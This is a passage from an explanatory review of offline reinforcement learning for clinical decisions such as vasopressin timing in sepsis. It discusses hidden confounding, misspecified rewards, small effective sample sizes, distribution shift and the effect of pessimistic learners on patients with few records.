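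Randomised trials give less reason for optimism about vasopressin. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04, for drugs of this type. Patients who are less ill may benefit most, which would fit the policy's tendency to start early. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports no overall difference in survival in a trial of 778 patients. Among those on lower doses of norepinephrine, however, 35.8% of the vasopressin group had died after 90 days, compared with 46.1% of the others. Later trials often fail to replicate subgroup results like this.

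In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah points out that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line favours a real-world trial in which a human checks each decision, but suggests updating the model with newer offline methods first.

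### Recognising dead ends

All the policies above were trained to maximize average return, with or without a penalty for sparse data. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used CVaR instead. Their program warns doctors that a patient is approaching a dead end, a state from which death is unavoidable, but it does not choose treatments.

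In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues proposed a way to identify suspect treatments and dead-end states by training two critics on the same medical records. One uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, so with exact estimates its value for a treatment is minus the probability of death if all later treatment is as good as possible. The other uses a reward of 1 for survival and 0 otherwise. A treatment is suspect if both values fall below set thresholds. The method flags a patient's state as a dead end if each critic's median value over all treatments is below its threshold.

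Killian and colleagues replaced each critic in the old program with a distributional one, computed CVaR from it, and added the CQL penalty. CVaR is never higher than the average, so the new program is more cautious than the old one. They trained it on records from MIMIC-IV. Of the 6,188 patients with sepsis in the study, 836 died. The possible treatments were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the program reassessed each patient every hour.

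The test set had 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the warnings separate the two groups across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| | Average return | CVaR of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No CQL penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| CQL penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Pessimism and CVaR each raise the score by about 0.11 on their own, but together they raise it by only 0.13, so adding CVaR to pessimism gains about 0.02.

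Even that small gain may have little to do with risk aversion. The return here is either −1 or 0, so if a patient's probability of death is p, the exact CVaR at level α is −p/α, or −1 once p exceeds α. At α = 0.1, a 2% risk of death becomes −0.2 and a 5% risk becomes −0.5. This rescaling keeps patients in the same order, except that all risks above 10% become −1, so it cannot improve a score that already covers every threshold. The gain must come from differences in how the networks learn, much as CODAC's quantiles improved its average return on robot tasks where risk was irrelevant.

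The stretched scale also helps to explain the earlier warnings. Killian and colleagues report that their program raises the alarm an average of 10 hours earlier than the original. In a small grid problem, where the warning came three steps earlier, they set the alarm threshold at −0.15 for the average and −0.5 for CVaR at α = 0.1. With exact estimates, these thresholds correspond to a 15% and a 5% risk of death, and an alarm set at a lower risk will sound sooner. They chose both thresholds to limit false alarms, but among the hospital patients, the alarms came earlier by similar amounts for survivors and for those who died.

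A mistaken warning could be dangerous if doctors took it as a reason to give up on a patient. The researchers say nobody should deny patients treatment based on the program alone.

Explicitly risk-averse studies like this one are rare. Killian and colleagues remark that health researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to maximise the expected return. The field is also small. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found 46 studies of personalised or adaptive treatment published from 2014 to 2024 that met their criteria. The choice of reward may partly explain why so few studies are risk-averse, since risk aversion makes no difference when the only outcomes are survival and death. Risk aversion could change the decision in studies with graded rewards, such as those of vasopressin and liver transplants,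 but those studies did not use it.

### Results in patients

There are no reports of doctors treating patients by following any of the policies described so far. The clearest example of such use in the wider field is RL-DITR, a program that learned from hospital records to adjust insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. In 2023 Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a trial in which 16 hospital patients received the doses it recommended. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre.

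That change was measured in real patients, but the trial had no comparison group. Hospital patients with high blood glucose usually improve once someone adjusts their insulin carefully, so the result does not show that the program did better than a doctor would have. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal uncommon harms. If a dangerous fall in blood glucose affected one patient in 50, a trial of that size would have a 72% chance of including no cases.

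No randomised trial of a policy trained offline with a conservative objective appears to have reported results by December 2026. Randomised trials have tested other uses of reinforcement learning in medicine. REINFORCE, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, used it to personalise messages encouraging people to take their medication. But that program adapted to patients' responses during the trial, so it could correct its mistakes in a way that an offline learner cannot.

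*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, the trial that comes closest to testing the vasopressin policy. The trial randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors, expressed as norepinephrine, reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when they judge it necessary. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the policy's general advice to start early, but it would not show that using a dozen measurements to choose the hour for each patient works better than a fixed threshold.

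## Why the guarantees weaken on clinical data

The theorems about pessimism assume that each outcome depends only on the recorded state and the action, that the reward measures what the hospital cares about, that the data cover the states and actions a good policy would reach, and that future patients will respond as past ones did. Hospital records can violate all four assumptions, and a penalty for sparse data helps only with coverage.

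### Decisions made for unrecorded reasons

Suppose 10,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are frail in a way that doctors can see and nobody records. Frail patients recover 50% of the time and the others 90%, whether or not they get a certain drug. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

Of the 5,000 patients who got the drug, 4,000 were frail. The recovery rate was 58% among patients who got the drug and 82% among the 5,000 who did not. The drug, though harmless, therefore appears to lower the recovery rate by 24 percentage points.

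A count-based penalty doesn't help, because both choices have many records. At a 5% risk of error, the penalty is 0.021 for each, so the lower bounds are 0.56 with the drug and 0.80 without it. With a million patients, the penalty would shrink to 0.002, but the gap between the bounds would remain.

Now suppose the drug raises both groups' recovery rates by ten points. Its recorded rate would be 68%, still well below 82%, so a pessimistic learner would withhold it. The theoretical bound on the loss is twice the penalty, or 0.042, but the true loss is 0.10. The lower bound of 0.80 for withholding the drug is also wrong, since only 70% of patients would recover if nobody received it.

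Frailty is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) describe the same pattern in sepsis in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, where the sickest patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment for this reason. CQL does not protect against hidden confounding, according to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026). The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says the assumption that every important factor was recorded "is rarely true", and gives doctors' overall impression of a patient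 as an example of a factor that goes unrecorded.

Staying close to what doctors did can also produce a bad policy. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, point out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and that the records do not label these cases. They tested two policies by raising the recorded level of lactate, a blood marker of shock. Under the guidelines, this increase calls for more treatment. A policy trained to imitate doctors cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. A second policy, trained with CQL and without previous doses as an input, increased it by about 10%. Fitted Q-evaluation nevertheless scored the imitator slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4). The second policy's training also gave extra weight to non-zero doses, so the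 comparison does not show which difference mattered.

### Putting limits on a hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis starts from an assumed limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences treatment, and works out the range of results that would fit the records. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a version called the marginal sensitivity model. In its usual form, the hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most a fixed number. In the example where the drug has no effect, half of all patients get it, so the overall odds are even. Frailty raises them to 4 to 1, so the correct limit is 4. Leaving sampling error aside, the possible recovery rates are

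| Assumed limit | Everyone gets the drug | Nobody gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 44–69% | 73–87% |
| 4 | 36–74% | 55–89% |

The true rate is 70% in both columns. With a limit of 4, the ranges overlap and the hospital learns that it cannot answer the question from the records. With a limit of 2, it would wrongly conclude that the drug does harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation when the range is narrow, but that is safe only if the assumed limit is high enough, and the hospital cannot determine the limit from the records.

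Jin and colleagues choose policies by their worst-case average outcome or their worst-case improvement. With a limit of 4, the guaranteed recovery rate is 55% for never giving the drug and 36% for always giving it. Since 70% of patients recover now, a hospital that wanted a guaranteed improvement would adopt neither policy.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, do not use an explicit limit. They train several models, called worlds, that differ in what the hidden factor is and how it affects doctors' choices and patients' outcomes. In the example, one world could have no hidden factor and a harmful drug, while in another the drug could do nothing and frailty could explain all the apparent harm. Both worlds reproduce the records exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Pace and colleagues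 call this delphic uncertainty, to distinguish it from epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their algorithm measures how much each Q-value varies across worlds and subtracts λ times that variance from CQL's target.

This penalty would not correct the ranking of the drug in the example. Giving the drug to everyone has a value of 0.58 in one world and 0.70 in the other, while withholding it has a value of 0.82 or 0.70. The two variances are equal, so both options receive the same penalty and their ranking doesn't change. The method can help when confounding affects some actions more than others. In the sepsis simulation that Pace and colleagues used, an unrecorded diagnosis of diabetes confounded only the results of vasopressors, and their algorithm outperformed CQL, especially when the confounding was strong.

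Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, hiding up to 14 recorded variables from the learner and then using them to evaluate the policies. With all 14 hidden, their method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for CQL and 59.6 for imitation. With nothing hidden, it scored 67.6 and CQL scored 68.2. The evaluation can correct only for variables the hospital recorded. The method also requires the trained worlds to include something close to the truth. If every world left out frailty, for example, the penalty would be small. Pace and colleagues say that how best to choose the worlds is an open question.

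Extra variables can sometimes remove the bias. One kind, called an instrument, changes which treatment a patient gets but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, if only one of two wards stocked the drug and free beds alone determined where patients went, the hospital could compare the wards. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses instruments and indirect measurements of the hidden factor to estimate the true effects, then applies pessimism to the remaining statistical error. The records alone cannot prove that a variable is a valid instrument. If sicker patients tended to go to one ward, the comparison would be confounded again.

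### What the reward leaves out

Survival to discharge is a natural reward because hospitals record it reliably and nobody disputes its importance. But the reward comes only once, after many decisions. It also counts a patient who dies a week after going home as a success. Frommeyer and colleagues list other things that matter to patients, including side effects, cost and quality of life.

Shaped rewards add points during treatment for signs of improvement, such as better blood pressure or a lower organ-failure score. These points make learning easier but can outweigh the outcome itself. Suppose survival is worth 1 and each day of normal blood pressure is worth 0.05. Treatment A saves 80% of patients and keeps blood pressure normal on three days out of seven, for an average total of 0.95. Treatment B saves 70% and keeps it normal on all seven days, for an average total of 1.05. Maximizing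 this reward therefore means choosing B, which results in ten more deaths per 100 patients, and no amount of data would change that. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to harmful overuse of vasopressors. Yu and Huang note that the usual short-term indicators in sepsis do not necessarily track mortality.

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on the same kind of records, from 47,144 stays. One policy aimed only to reduce pain, while the other also aimed to reduce deaths up to 30 days after discharge, which were weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Patients whose doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy died more often (a correlation of 0.12), while those whose doses were closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.32). For patients with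 many other illnesses, the pain-only policy favoured more opioids and the joint policy fewer.

These correlations don't show that either policy affects survival. A learner rewarded for survival will favour the doses survivors received, regardless of why they survived, so some negative correlation is likely even if the doses make no difference. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe their findings as preliminary and observational.

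A custom reward can also inflate a policy's apparent advantage over clinicians. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) used a reward that penalised unnecessary increases in herbal treatment. Their policy had an estimated average reward of 0.552, compared with 0.063 for the clinicians, who were not aiming for that reward. The gap in actual results was less dramatic, with patients in remission at the next visit 70% of the time when the clinician's choice matched the policy and 60% when it did not.

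Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a problem with outcome-based rewards in data on 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The reward depended mainly on a disability score from 0 to 6, measured three months after the stroke, with an added penalty for early deterioration. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that a CQL policy improved on the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. When Rhee adjusted each patient's reward by subtracting the outcome predicted by their condition on admission, the estimated gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

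Rhee attributes the original gain to the severity of illness reflected in the reward. But subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers the true value of both policies equally, so it cannot change the true difference between them. The drop in the estimated gain therefore points to an error in the evaluation. Either fitted Q-evaluation adjusted poorly for severity, or the predictions used details missing from the policy's state. A standard check for hidden confounding had missed the problem, because its result suggested that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the gain.

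### How few records match a new policy

Importance sampling can evaluate a new policy using only patients whose doctors happened to make the same decisions as the policy. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would match the policy at every step, assuming that agreement at each decision is independent of agreement at the others.

| Agreement per decision | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
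|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 | 0 |

The usual formula for the effective sample size of patients with weights w is (Σw)²/Σw². If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 4.

Gottesman and colleagues found an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. With 36 effective patients and a survival rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a claimed gain of five points would be well within the error. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 250 effective patients. In Rhee's stroke data, each patient had only two decisions, but the effective sample was still just 0.21% of the patients, or about 94.

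More elaborate estimators do not remove the problem. Doubly robust methods combine importance sampling with a learned model, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they still depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four estimators, two of them doubly robust, on sepsis data and judged all of them unreliable.

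A policy with a small effective sample can still be good. A pessimistic learner can combine steps from different patients, so it may have enough data to find a good policy even when there is too little for importance sampling to confirm it. The hospital would then have to rely on the learner's assumptions.

### Choosing settings without trials

Without a simulator, a hospital has to use its records to choose the penalty weight λ, the risk level and the definition of the state. The learner's own Q-values are unreliable for this because, as Rhee found, they overstated gains by a factor of 5 to 131 relative to fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which policy rankings from fitted Q-evaluation correlated at 0.89 with the true rankings, while the correlation for rankings from the learner's Q-values was below 0.3.

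In their study of loop diuretics, Lee and colleagues compared settings across ten splits of the older records and rejected any policy whose effective sample size was below a cutoff. With one split and one way of summarising patients into states, the worst policy this process could select had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%. With several of each, the worst policy's estimated rate was 5.7%.

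No candidate policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set without the rule that left many decisions to the doctors. With the rule, the effective sample size was 3,168 for the 6,805 test stays, and 550 for the 2,152 stays in which the policy departed from usual practice. Such a rule makes the evaluation more reliable by excluding policies that differ much from what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues therefore expect offline learning to be most reliable for refining existing practice rather than discovering new treatments.

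### When future patients differ

Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of care change. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 paper by Nauka and colleagues on the difficulty of moving sepsis policies from intensive care to emergency care.

Coherent risk measures protect against some of these changes. CVaR at α = 0.1 remains a lower bound on the average outcome as long as no course of treatment becomes more than ten times as likely. If a group with poor outcomes made up 2% of past patients, the guarantee would still hold if the group grew to 20%, but not if it grew to 50%, as it might at a specialist hospital. Long treatments can exceed the limit more easily because daily changes in probability multiply. If probabilities can rise by a factor of up to 1.25 each day, a ten-day course stays within the limit, but a 20-day course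 can become 87 times as likely.

The guarantee does not cover other changes, such as a complication that never occurred before or a new laboratory test that gives different readings for the same blood, causing the policy to misjudge patients' states. It also assumes that the probabilities of past outcomes under the policy are correct, but hidden confounding can distort the estimates. In the frailty example, CVaR at α = 0.6 is 0.70 without the drug, which happens to equal the true recovery rate, and 0.30 with it, so the learner still wrongly prefers to withhold the drug.

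Liao and colleagues address differences between hospitals by combining data from several sources to estimate what would happen at a new one. Their method requires knowing which causes and effects stay the same across hospitals, which no penalty can provide.

### What caution costs patients with few records

Pessimism tends to preserve existing practice wherever doctors have rarely tried anything else. Suppose a new drug cures 80% of patients and the old one cures 60%, in both a large group and a small one. The large group has 1,000 records of each drug, while the small group has 1,000 of the old drug and 20 of the new. With the penalty used for the frailty example, and recorded rates equal to the true ones, the lower bounds are

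| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 0.55 | **0.75** |
| Small group | **0.55** | 0.47 |

The learner switches the large group to the better drug and leaves the small group on the worse one. Sixteen more records with the same cure rate would have changed the decision, but the hospital would never collect them if it followed the policy strictly.

Combining the two groups would solve the problem if they responded alike, but could do harm otherwise. Real groups can be even smaller. The diuretics data of Lee and colleagues include 36,570 hospital stays, with 141 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 27 by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. At the overall death rate, 27 stays would include one or two deaths. Rare diseases raise the same difficulty, and Frommeyer and colleagues note that rare cancers together account for a fifth of US cancer diagnoses.

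Hidden confounding may also affect groups unequally. Ren and Liao suggest that a program that mistakes comfort care for treatment could undertreat some groups more than others, because end-of-life decisions differ by race and income. They did not measure whether this happens.

A defender of pessimism can reply that the learner should not rely on 20 records, and that the hospital should run a trial. Random assignment would also keep unrecorded reasons for treatment from biasing the comparison. A trial with about 80 patients on each drug would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between cure rates of 60% and 80%. Rhee found no clear overall benefit and likewise proposed a subgroup, defined by stroke severity, for a future trial.

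The reply is sound, but it depends on someone noticing that a trial is needed. A policy that only recommends the old drug does not show whether the new one is worse or merely untested. Liu and colleagues' program avoids this problem by offering doctors several options with confidence estimates and marking those that are rare in the data. A trial may also need many hospitals, since a group with 27 stays in five years is too small to fill a trial at a single site.

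### Bad outcomes across patients and for one patient

Risk aversion does not necessarily protect small groups either. Suppose that under one policy every patient has a 10% chance of gaining no healthy years and a 90% chance of gaining ten. Under another, a tenth of patients always gain none and the rest always gain ten. CVaR at α = 0.1, calculated over all patients, is 0 for both policies, so it does not distinguish a risk that everyone shares from harm that always falls on the same people. If the hospital can identify those people in advance, it can look for a different treatment for them.

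Calculating CVaR over all patients can also miss a risk to individuals. Suppose a tenth of patients are so ill that they gain one year whatever the hospital does. The others can take a safe drug that always adds eight years, or a risky one that adds ten years 95% of the time and three years otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes are all those of the very ill, so CVaR at the 10% level is one year with either drug, and the risky drug has the higher average. For one of the healthier patients, CVaR is 8 years with the safe drug and 6.5 with the risky one. A hospital that wants to protect each patient from a bad outcome has to measure risk separately for each kind of patient, which leaves even fewer records for estimating each tail.
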